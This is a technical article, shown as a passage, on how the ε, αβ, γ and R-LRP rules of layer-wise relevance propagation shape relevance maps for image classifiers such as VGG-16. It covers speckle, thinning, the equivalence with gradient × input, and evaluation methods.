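# Artifacts in layer-wise relevance propagation: how the ε and αβ rules change the maps

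## How LRP makes a relevance map and what ε, α and β control

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. It takes the score that the network gave to a class, such as "rooster", and divides it among the pixels of the input image. Each pixel's share, called its relevance, is positive if the pixel counted towards the class and negative if it counted against it. A relevance map, which many papers call a heatmap, shows these values as an image.

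Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defining it by constraints rather than a single formula. The relevance in every layer must add up to the score, and every neuron must pass down as much relevance as it received. Many formulas meet these conditions at least roughly, and the paper already offered several. For the same network and photograph, the choice of formula alone can visibly change the map.

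### From pixels to a score

A colour image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neuron in the first layer takes a small window of that grid, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases.

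A convolutional layer slides one set of weights over the whole image, so a pattern such as a diagonal edge triggers the same response wherever it occurs. Each layer has many such sets, and their outputs are the next layer's input. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids by replacing each small block of numbers with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). The layers near the end are fully connected, which means every neuron takes in all the outputs of the layer before. The last of these layers produces one score per class. Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, but LRP normally starts from the score before that step.

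VGG-16, a 2014 network that researchers still use to test explanation methods, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and it needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 × 224 pixels (Samek, Arras and colleagues, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2022).

Most of what follows concerns a single neuron, so some notation helps. Input i has activation aᵢ and weight wᵢ. Its contribution is the product

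zᵢ = aᵢwᵢ

and the neuron's sum is

z = z₁ + z₂ + … + b

where b is the bias. The neuron's output is z if z is positive and 0 if not.

### Passing the score back

If the whole model were one weighted sum, the score would be the sum of the pixels' contributions plus a bias, and each pixel's relevance could be its own contribution, zᵢ. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum over pixels, but each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so LRP works on one neuron at a time.

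LRP starts at the output neuron for the chosen class, which receives a relevance equal to its score. This neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, the neurons in the layer below, and they divide their shares in turn until the relevance reaches the pixels. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it gets back from each of them. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where no current is lost at the junctions and the currents at the far ends add up to the current that entered.

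ReLU steps need no rule because relevance passes through them unchanged. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so any rule for weighted sums works. For max pooling, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest input in the block, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations. Everything else depends on how a neuron divides its relevance R among its weighted inputs.

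The basic rule, LRP-0, divides in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = (zᵢ / z) · R

An input that supplied half of the sum z gets half of the relevance R. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to z gets relevance of the opposite sign to R, which is how negative relevance enters a map. The bias b is also part of z, so it takes a fraction b/z of the relevance. No input receives that share, so relevance is only approximately conserved in networks with biases, unless the software spreads the bias's share over the inputs.

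The rule's weakness is that it divides by z. When a neuron's large positive and large negative contributions nearly cancel, z is close to zero and the shares have no upper limit. Bach and colleagues pointed this out when they proposed the rule. A decade later, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) still treats division by small sums as the main drawback of the LRP family. It proposes a variant that avoids this division in ordinary layers but satisfies conservation only up to a constant factor.

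The ε rule is the first of the standard repairs. It pushes the denominator away from zero by a constant ε:

Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z)) · R

where sign(z) is +1 for a sum of zero or more and −1 for a negative sum. The result equals the LRP-0 share multiplied by |z| / (|z| + ε), and this factor is the easiest way to see what ε does. A neuron whose sum is 99 times ε passes on 99% of its relevance. A neuron whose sum equals ε passes on half, and one whose sum is far smaller than ε passes on almost nothing. The rest vanishes from the map. So ε works as a soft threshold on neurons: those with weak or contradictory inputs drop out, and the others carry on nearly as before. If ε is very large, hardly any relevance reaches the pixels at all.

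Some papers, including Nyiri and Gibaru's, print the ε rule without the sign function. This is harmless in the hidden layers of a plain ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative sum outputs zero, contributes nothing to the next layer and so has no relevance to divide. It can matter at the output, where a class may have a negative score. For example, if z = −0.2 and ε = 0.2, the denominator z + ε is zero.

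Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smaller value gave finer-grained maps with more negative relevance. They suspected that neurons with small sums produce much of the negative relevance, because a small sum often means that positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and that a large ε suppresses these neurons. They called this a qualitative argument, which they had checked on a small number of images.

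Their other repair was the αβ rule, which never lets positive and negative contributions cancel:

Rᵢ = (α · zᵢ⁺ / z⁺ − β · zᵢ⁻ / z⁻) · R

Here zᵢ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁺ is the sum of all the positive contributions. zᵢ⁻ and z⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. Each of the two fractions sums to 1 over all inputs, so the inputs with positive contributions share αR, those with negative contributions share −βR, and the total is (α − β)R. Conservation therefore requires α − β = 1. The two common settings are α = 1 with β = 0, written α1β0, and α = 2 with β = 1, or α2β1.

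The αβ rule removes the small denominator, but it also fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance at β to α for every neuron that has contributions of both signs, regardless of their sizes. For example, if a neuron has contributions of +3 and −0.01, the negative input hardly affects it. For a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives shares of about 1.003 and −0.003, while α2β1 gives 2 and −1. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the formula is 0/0, and under α2β1, software that sets this fraction to zero passes on 2R instead of R.

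The α1β0 setting drops negative contributions from the formula. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that, for non-negative activations, this setting is equivalent to two methods derived differently in earlier work, the z⁺ rule and excitation backprop. Two implementations described as α1β0 can still treat the bias differently. The original definition includes a positive bias in z⁺, where it takes relevance away from the inputs. The sample code of Montavon and colleagues sets the bias to zero, so all the relevance goes to the inputs.

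The γ rule dates from 2019 and lies between LRP-0 and α1β0. It enlarges the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

Rᵢ = aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σ aₕ(wₕ + γwₕ⁺) · R

The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs h, and wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, the positive contributions increasingly outweigh the negative ones and the rule approaches α1β0. At an active neuron, the enlarged positive terms also keep the denominator away from zero. Unlike in the αβ rule, the negative relevance an input gets stays related to how much it inhibits the neuron.

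The γ and αβ rules assume inputs that are zero or positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values often are after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts an average. Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore recommend separate rules for the first layer. They also use the ε rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional ones. Researchers call an assignment of different rules to different layers a composite. Some composites include a flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs.

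The formula above subtracts the β term, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0, and every value of β from here on follows that convention. Montavon and colleagues and Samek, Arras and colleagues use it too. The 2015 paper adds the β term and requires α + β = 1, so the setting now known as α2β1 appears there as α = +2, β = −1. Arbabzadeh, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, and Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) also write it that way. Both versions describe the same rule, and flipping the sign of β converts one to the other.

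*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) mixes the two sign conventions for β. It prints the formula with a plus sign but gives the setting as α = 2, β = 1. Taken literally, this would triple the relevance at each neuron with contributions of both signs and assign positive relevance to inputs that inhibited the neuron. The study used a preset from the iNNvestigate software package, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who implements the rule as printed will get different results.

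### One neuron worked by hand

For example, suppose a neuron has no bias and three inputs, which contribute +3, −2.9 and +0.1, for a sum of 0.2. The neuron has a relevance of 1 to distribute among them. The table shows each input's share under each rule. The last column shows the −2.9 input's share after normalization, which divides all three shares by the largest, as most display software does.

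| Rule | Input +3 | Input −2.9 | Input +0.1 | Total | Input −2.9, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.97 |
| ε rule, ε = 0.2 | 7.5 | −7.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.97 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 1.818 | −0.879 | 0.061 | 1 | −0.48 |
| α1β0 | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 | 1 | 0 |
| α2β1 | 1.935 | −1 | 0.065 | 1 | −0.52 |

Suppose the three inputs are neighbouring pixels and the map shows positive relevance in red and negative in blue. Under LRP-0, a strong red pixel sits beside an almost equally strong blue one, and the third pixel is barely tinted. The red and blue values are each more than fourteen times the neuron's relevance in magnitude. They are also sensitive to small changes in the contributions. If the second contribution moves from −2.9 to −2.99, or about 3%, the shares become 27.3, −27.2 and 0.9.

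The ε rule with ε = 0.2 halves the relevance of all three pixels. A picture of these pixels alone would look the same as before, because they all shrank by the same factor. In the full map, however, the red and blue pair fades relative to the rest, because a neuron with a sum of 10 loses only 2% of its relevance to the same ε.

With α1β0, the map has one red pixel and one very faint red one, and the pixel that contributed −2.9 is blank. The map doesn't show that this pixel cut the neuron's output from 3.1 to 0.2. With α2β1, the pixel appears in blue, at about half the strength of the red.

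In every row of the table, the +0.1 input gets one thirtieth of the relevance that the +3 input gets. All of these rules divide relevance among a neuron's positive contributions in the same proportions. ε, γ, α and β change how much relevance the negative contributions get and how much the neuron as a whole counts relative to its neighbours. In a deep network, LRP makes both adjustments at every layer, and their effects compound.

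### From numbers to a picture

Between the relevance values and the image on the page there are several more choices, and papers do not always report them.

LRP gives three values for each pixel of a colour image, one per channel, and users typically add them. If the three inputs in the table were the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, then LRP-0, the γ rule, α1β0 and α2β1 would all give that pixel a relevance of 1. The sum would hide any large positive and negative relevances that cancel within the pixel, but these would stand out if the inputs were three separate pixels.

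Some authors then drop the sign. For overlays on the original image, Samek, Arras and colleagues took absolute values and blurred the result with a Gaussian whose width was 0.02 times the image size, or about two and a half pixels on their 128-pixel images. They also showed the raw maps. The blur makes a map easier to read, but it also smooths over any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Taking absolute values before blurring turns a fine red and blue pattern into a solid patch, whereas blurring first nearly erases it.

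Bach and colleagues then scaled the map by dividing it by its largest absolute value, so that all values fell between −1 and +1. This discards the map's total, which is why the ε row of the table looks like the LRP-0 row once scaled. One extreme pixel can also make the rest of the map look empty. If a single cancelling neuron produces a value of 15 in a background pixel, an object whose pixels all have a relevance of 0.5 gets only about 3% of the colour range. Each map has its own maximum, so the same shade of red in two maps may represent very different amounts of relevance.

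The last step in making a relevance map is applying a colour scale. Bach and colleagues used the jet scale, in which values near zero are green, positive ones yellow to red, and negative ones blue. A 2020 study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. On the jet scale, an irrelevant background is saturated green and a small departure from zero changes its hue, whereas the same departure would be hard to see on a scale with white in the middle.

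Nyiri and Gibaru object that heatmaps depend too much on such settings. They instead show only the most relevant 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of pixels, as a black and white mask. This removes the scaling problem, but the mask is the same for a map with one sharp peak and a nearly even map that ranks the pixels in the same order.

### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a pattern in a relevance map that comes from the rule, the architecture or the arithmetic rather than from what the model used. For the single neuron, we can identify artifacts by comparing each input's contribution with its share of the relevance. For example, α1β0 assigns zero relevance to the contribution of −2.9, and α2β1 assigns a relevance of −1 to a contribution of −0.01.

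It is hard to know whether a relevance map fits a deep network's decision process, because there is no independent record of which pixels the model relied on. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) still lists this as an open difficulty. Several apparent substitutes for such a record are poor ones.

Common sense can mislead when judging whether a relevance map contains an artifact. Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A map with a bright spot on the tag looks broken, but it correctly showed what the model was using. In a map for a tabby cat, Bach and colleagues found relevance on the road under the animal as well as on its fur, and they noted that the road had a similar colour and texture. The network may have mistaken asphalt for fur, but relevance that had leaked from the cat to its surroundings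 would look much the same, so the map alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Relevance outside an object's outline is not necessarily an artifact. Bach and colleagues chose not to score their maps of handwritten digits by how much relevance fell on the pen strokes, because the empty space at the left of a 3, where an 8 would have ink, is part of what makes it a 3. When they inverted the blank pixels with the highest relevance, the score for the correct digit fell quickly and the threes turned into eights. Similarly, sky in a photograph can be evidence for an aeroplane.

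Conservation does not help much either, because a rule can conserve the score and still misrepresent what each input did. The 2015 paper contains an example, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the neuron in the table, it would give 0.5, 0.483 and 0.017. These values add up to exactly 1, but the 0.483 goes to the input that nearly brought the neuron's output to zero, so the map would show that input as the second-largest positive contribution.

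The problem with comparing several explanation methods is that they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an experiment with six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method depends on assumptions, and that authors should report those assumptions along with the map. For LRP, that means reporting at least the rule and its parameters for each layer. Even a complete report doesn't show which of two conflicting maps contains the artifact.

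Researchers therefore use indirect checks, four of which are common. Pixel flipping removes pixels from most to least relevant and measures how fast the class score falls. A steep fall counts in favour of the map. Bach and colleagues introduced the method on images of digits, where inverting a pixel is a natural way to remove it, but on photographs the result depends partly on what replaces the pixel.

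The localisation ratio is the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the labelled box around the object. A low ratio can mean that the map is bad or that the model relies on the background. Samek, Montavon and colleagues used a similar ratio to measure reliance on the background, and found that context mattered far more for chairs and sofas than for aeroplanes and sheep.

A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned, although researchers disagree about how to measure the change.

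The fourth check uses data with a known answer, usually artificial images in which the experimenter has chosen which pixels determine the label. Relevance assigned to other pixels is then suspect, provided the network learned the intended rule rather than some other regularity in the images.

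## Noisy maps when ε is small, thinned maps when it is large

Applying LRP-0 to every layer of VGG-16 produces a finely speckled map, with positive and negative pixels side by side. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured this on 200 photographs and found that half of the relevance was negative. On average, the network's bias terms received 92% of the score, leaving 8% for all the pixels together.

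They also ran a version of pixel flipping. They ranked patches of 16 × 16 pixels by total relevance and blurred them one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. With a good map, the network's score falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so a larger area between the two curves indicates a better map. The area was 0.053 for LRP-0, −0.001 for a random map and 0.431 for α1β0. LRP-0 did poorly partly because positive and negative values largely cancel within a patch, so the ranking depends on small remainders.

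The signs in the speckle look like noise, but the size of the values does follow the object to some extent. On 200 photographs of cats and dogs, 74% of LRP-0's absolute relevance fell on the animal, compared with 58% for a random map and 82% for α1β0.

Researchers usually blame the speckle either on division by sums close to zero or on the network's noisy gradient. These explanations overlap more than they seem to.

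### Division by a small sum

In 2025, Nyiri and Gibaru illustrated the problem that small denominators cause in LRP-0, using handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds. They trained a network of three fully connected layers on these 50 × 50 images, which reached 91% validation accuracy. They found the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest to be unrepresentative. They then tried a pre-trained VGG-16 on two ImageNet photographs and called the result disappointing.

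The grey background allows every pixel to receive relevance. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the background is black and its pixels usually have the value zero. A pixel with the value zero contributes nothing to any neuron, so LRP-0 gives it no relevance, whatever the weights are. Maps of ordinary MNIST digits therefore look clean partly because most of the image cannot receive relevance.

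The demonstration shows that the maps are noisy, but it doesn't trace the noise to particular neurons with small sums. Small sums alone may not explain the noise, because a neuron whose output is close to zero has little effect on the layers above, so its relevance should be small too. If the relevance shrinks as fast as the sum, dividing by the sum doesn't produce large values. A short calculation can determine whether the relevance shrinks that fast.

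### Why LRP-0 is the same as gradient × input

A neuron i feeds several neurons j in the next layer through weights wᵢⱼ. We can write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor c, which we call the neuron's message, so that Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. Montavon and colleagues split relevance the same way to analyse α1β0.

The sum of an active ReLU neuron equals its activation, so the ε rule becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (aⱼ + ε) · aⱼcⱼ

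where the sum runs over the active neurons j, since the inactive ones have no relevance. Dividing both sides by aᵢ gives the message of neuron i:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · gⱼ · cⱼ, with gⱼ = aⱼ / (aⱼ + ε)

The factor gⱼ lies between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of its message that neuron j passes on.

At ε = 0, every active neuron has g = 1, and the message is the weighted sum of the messages from the active neurons above. Backpropagation uses the same formula to compute derivatives in a ReLU network, because a small increase in aᵢ changes the sum of each active neuron j by wᵢⱼ times that increase and leaves the inactive neurons at zero. Both calculations start from 1 at the output, where the relevance is the score itself, so the message is the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's activation. At the bottom of the network, each pixel's relevance is its value times the derivative of the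 score with respect to that pixel, which is gradient × input.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early proof that, for networks with piecewise linear activations, the ε-rule map equals the gradient times the input in the limit as ε goes to zero. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proves this layer by layer for networks with ReLU and max pooling. Both proofs count the biases as inputs. The max-pooling layers must give all the relevance to the largest input, as the derivative does. If they divide it in proportion to the activations, the two maps differ.

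For other activation functions, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP with a negligible ε is still a form of backpropagation, but it replaces the derivative with the ratio of a neuron's output to its input. Both equal 1 for an active ReLU neuron, but they differ for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Gibaru and Nyiri tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network with GELU activations and layer normalisation, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between LRP-0 and gradient × input. LRP-0 did better in their blurring test, scoring 0.216 against 0.063. LRP-0 is therefore equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks such as VGG-16, but not in all networks, and its maps may be less speckled elsewhere.

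### What remains of the small-sum explanation

At ε = 0, the small sum drops out of the formula for the message. In the earlier example, where a neuron had contributions of +3, −2.9 and +0.1, the shares were inflated because the neuron's relevance was set to 1. With a message of 1, its relevance is only 0.2, the same as its output, and each input's share equals its contribution.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that software can compute LRP-0 as gradient × input, which avoids division and so needs no ε for stability. A map computed this way is just as speckled, so the speckle does not come from numerical instability.

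Small sums still matter, but for a different reason. A neuron with contributions of +3, +2.9 and +0.1 has an output of 6, thirty times that of the neuron above. With the same message, its inputs get 3, 2.9 and 0.1, so both neurons add values of the same size to the map. LRP-0 thus fills the map with large positive and negative values from neurons that barely affect the score.

These marks also appear and disappear abruptly. When the neuron's sum is slightly above zero, its inputs get values near 3 and −3. Once the sum falls below zero, they get no relevance from this neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel, not on the size of the change that triggers it. In their worked example, one input loses 2 units of relevance and another gains 2 while the score stays at 6. The ε rule makes the change gradual, because g falls smoothly to zero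 along with the activation.

True inflation can occur if the formula leaves out the bias. Nyiri and Gibaru write LRP-0 with only the inputs' contributions in the denominator. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −2.99 and the bias adds 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.51. If the neuron's relevance is also 0.51, the formula that includes the bias assigns the inputs 3 and −2.99. The formula without it divides by 0.01 instead of 0.51 and assigns them 153 and −152.49.

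Their printed ε rule omits the bias too. Because it also lacks the sign function, its denominator can reach zero even at an active neuron. This may be why they had numerical overflow on ResNet50, a 50-layer network. They had to raise ε above 1 to stop it, and they judged the resulting maps to be bad. Noise in two papers that report "LRP-0" may therefore have different sources, so it helps to check whether the denominator includes the bias.

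### Gradient noise and depth

The identity moves the question to the gradient: why should the derivative of the score differ so much between neighbouring pixels?

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They called this effect gradient shattering.

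They also derived how quickly the derivatives for two different inputs become uncorrelated as the network gets deeper. Each derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output that run only through active neurons. They assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that both inputs activate a quarter of them. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so a path through L layers that is active for one input has a probability of 1/2ᴸ of being active for both. The covariance between the two derivatives is also 1/2ᴸ, while the variance of each is 1. With 15 layers, only one in 32,768 of the paths active for one input is also active for the other.

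This result compares different inputs, whereas the speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one image. Convolution links the two by making the score roughly independent of small shifts. If shifting a photograph by one pixel didn't change the score at all, the derivative at a pixel's neighbour would equal the derivative at the pixel itself after the shift. So if the shift scrambles the derivatives, neighbouring pixels of the unshifted photograph must have unrelated derivatives. The argument is approximate because a real classifier's score does change somewhat when the image shifts.

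The theorem's conditions also differ from those of a trained VGG-16. It applies to fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. The assumption about common neurons holds on average with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums across a batch of images, but VGG-16 does not use it. In their simulations without batch normalisation, the proportion of neurons active for both inputs rose with depth, which would leave more paths in common. They found the same loss of structure in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but those networks also used batch normalisation. Networks with skip connections kept much more of the structure.

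Papers on LRP still often cite shattering as the cause. *ECQx* (2021) cites it when recommending the αβ rule for convolutional layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) also blames it for the overly complex LRP-0 maps of VGG-16. Those maps had a localisation ratio of 0.632, not far above the 0.547 of a uniform map. LRP-0 did better on CaffeNet, and the paper attributes the gap to depth, since CaffeNet has 13 layers by its count and VGG-16 has 21. However, the two networks were tested on different datasets, so depth is not the only difference.

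Disturbing the input of a trained network gives better evidence. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The median change in VGG-16's score was 0.000005. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, at least 13 times as much as the maps of α1β0 and two other variants of the αβ rule, which changed by 0.06 to 0.11%. The max-pooling changes can make any of these maps jump, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ReLU neurons.

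Montavon and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. They moved a handwritten 2 across the field of view of a trained convolutional network and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's score varied relatively little as the digit moved. The relevance in each quarter varied strongly with a gradient-based decomposition but was reasonably continuous with a set of rules built around α1β0.

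Whether the speckle counts as an artifact depends on what the map is for. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each image, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* calls the LRP-0 map a valid decomposition of that linear function, so in this sense the speckle is correct. Problems arise when we read a pixel's relevance as how much the score would drop without that pixel. *REACH* (2026), which applies gradient × input to networks that estimate radio channels between vehicles, describes this method as a first-order approximation to that drop. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same as the pixel's value goes to zero. In VGG-16 the slope changes long before that, which fits with LRP-0's poor result in the blurring test.

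### What a larger ε removes

The factor g = a/(a + ε) at a single neuron is the soft threshold described earlier. These factors multiply along a path through many layers. The table shows how much of a message survives with ε = 0.1 if every neuron on the path has the same activation. VGG-16 has 15 hidden layers with weights.

| Activation of each neuron | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 15 layers |
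|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 91% | 62% | 24% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 86% |

After one layer, the path with activations of 1 is almost as strong as the one with activations of 10. After 15 layers, it is little more than a quarter as strong, and the path with activations of 0.1 has vanished. Scaling the map to its largest value hides the overall loss, so the viewer sees a few strong features on an empty background. Faint textures and partly hidden objects tend to disappear first because they activate neurons only weakly.

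*ECQx* describes ε as absorbing the relevance of weak or contradictory contributions. Users generally want to remove the contradictory ones, but ε affects both kinds in the same way because g depends only on the neuron's sum. A neuron with a single contribution of +0.2 and one with contributions of +3 and −2.8 both have an activation of 0.2, so ε = 0.1 scales the messages from both by two thirds. The first neuron's input gets 0.13, while the second's inputs get 2 and −1.87, so the contradictory neuron still dominates the map.

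Suppressing that neuron's noise takes a much larger ε. With ε = 10, its inputs get relevances of 0.06 and −0.05. But a neuron whose contributions agree, at +3 and +2.8, now passes on only 37% of its relevance, and the input that contributed +0.2 on its own gets 0.004. An ε large enough to remove the speckle also removes much of the weak but consistent evidence.

Whether ε is large depends on the size of the activations. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network computes the same scores as before. But if the neuron's activation was 0.1, it is now 10, and with ε = 0.1 the neuron passes on 99% of its relevance instead of half. This rescaling does not affect LRP-0 or the αβ rule, because they depend only on the proportions between contributions.

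The same ε can therefore be negligible in one layer and destructive in another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls ε = 0.1 relatively large for a small network that models a chaotic system with three variables, and attributes a smoother result to it. Bach and colleagues used values up to ε = 100 on ImageNet. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* calls the choice of value "kind of arbitrary". Stating ε as a fraction of the typical activation in each layer would make settings easier to compare between networks.

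If ε is far larger than every activation, g is approximately a/ε. The constant 1/ε scales the whole map, and normalisation removes it, so raising ε further leaves the displayed map unchanged instead of making it blank. Each path in this map is weighted in proportion to the product of the activations along it, so at every layer a neuron with an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as one with an activation of 1.

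### An early comparison of ε = 0.01, ε = 100 and α2β1

Samek, Binder and colleagues ran the first large test of these settings in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene datasets, SUN397 and MIT Places. The Caffe reference model classified the ImageNet images, and a network trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes.

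For each image, they ranked regions of 9 × 9 pixels by relevance and replaced the 100 most relevant ones with random values, one after another, which changed 15.7% of the image. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the network's output over all the steps, so higher is better. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

All the LRP settings beat the two older methods, deconvolution and sensitivity analysis, on all three datasets. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the pixel values, did worse than a random ranking on SUN397. Samek and colleagues plotted the scores as curves and wrote that the ε rule did slightly better than α2β1, but their text does not say which of the two ε values did better. They had taken all three settings from Bach and colleagues without tuning them, and expected the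 two rules to perform similarly after tuning.

This is hard to reconcile with the result on VGG-16, where LRP-0 barely beat a random map. An ε of 0.01 is normally close to LRP-0, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues left the ε rule out of their results table because it matched LRP-0. Depth could explain the difference, since the older networks were shallower and their gradients should be less noisy. The tests also differed: one replaced small regions with random values, and the other blurred larger patches. Samek and colleagues' printed formula also leaves the bias out of the denominator, so their ε rule may not reduce to gradient × input.

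Samek and colleagues measured speckle by the size of the compressed image file, because noisy maps compress badly. On ImageNet, the average LRP map took up 154 kilobytes as a PNG file, compared with 177 for sensitivity analysis. But they appear to have measured only α2β1, the setting they label LRP, so we can't tell from the file sizes whether ε = 100 gave cleaner maps than ε = 0.01.

### R-LRP and the limit of very large ε

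The variant that Nyiri and Gibaru proposed in 2025, called relative LRP or R-LRP, replaces the sum in the denominator with Mⱼ, the number of inputs of neuron j:

Rᵢ = k · Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Mⱼ · Rⱼ

The factor k depends on the numbers of neurons and connections in the layer, and there is no parameter to tune. In the paper, M for a convolution is the number of positions in the filter, such as 9 for a 3 × 3 filter.

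Substituting Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ as before shows that R-LRP passes on messages with gⱼ = aⱼ/Mⱼ, apart from the factor k. At very large ε, the ε rule has gⱼ = aⱼ/ε. In a layer where M and k are the same for every neuron, the two rules differ only by a constant factor, so they give the same map after normalisation. The pooling layers must also use the ε rule for the maps to match, because R-LRP multiplies by the activations there too. The match can also fail at image borders and in some layers with strides, where the number of connections varies from neuron to neuron.

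Nyiri and Gibaru present R-LRP as an alternative to the ε rule and don't draw this connection. In one test they kept only the most relevant input values of each image, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network still classified it correctly. On photographs of cats and dogs, with 15% of the values kept, a network built on VGG-16 was right 81% of the time with R-LRP and at most 62% with any other rule. On 2,000 ImageNet-style pictures in 1,000 classes, R-LRP did best and the ε rule did worst, with about 2.5% accuracy when they kept a quarter of the pixels. If ε was as small as in their digit tests, 0.01 or less, then the best and worst methods were the same rule at opposite extremes of ε.

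Their failure with ε > 1 on ResNet50 doesn't contradict this. ε must be about a hundred times the largest activation for the result to be within 1% of the limit, and R-LRP also needs an extra normalisation step at ResNet50's shortcut connections.

R-LRP gives cleaner maps but no longer conserves relevance. The paper says the rule conserves it up to a factor, but that factor differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose two neurons in the same layer each have a relevance of 1, no bias and the same number of inputs, and their sums are 10 and 1. LRP-0 gives a total of 1 to the inputs of each. R-LRP gives the first neuron's inputs ten times as much as the second's, so an even split becomes 91 to 9 in a single layer. A pixel's relevance is then no longer a share of the score, and comparing its size between two images has little meaning.

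R-LRP is also more sensitive than the ε rule to the scale of the activations. In the example where rescaling a neuron's weights by 100 left the scores unchanged, the ε rule with ε = 0.1 roughly doubled the message that the neuron passed on, whereas R-LRP would multiply it by 100. R-LRP has no ε to choose, but its maps depend instead on the scale that training gave each neuron, which the user can't control.

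## Maps that barely change with the class: α = 1, β = 0

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) computed two α1β0 maps on VGG-16 for a photograph of a cat and a dog, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". Both maps are smooth, without the speckle of LRP-0, but they are so similar that a viewer could not tell which one belonged to the cat. With each map scaled to 0–1, the L1 norm of their difference, a measure of total absolute difference, was 0.000371.

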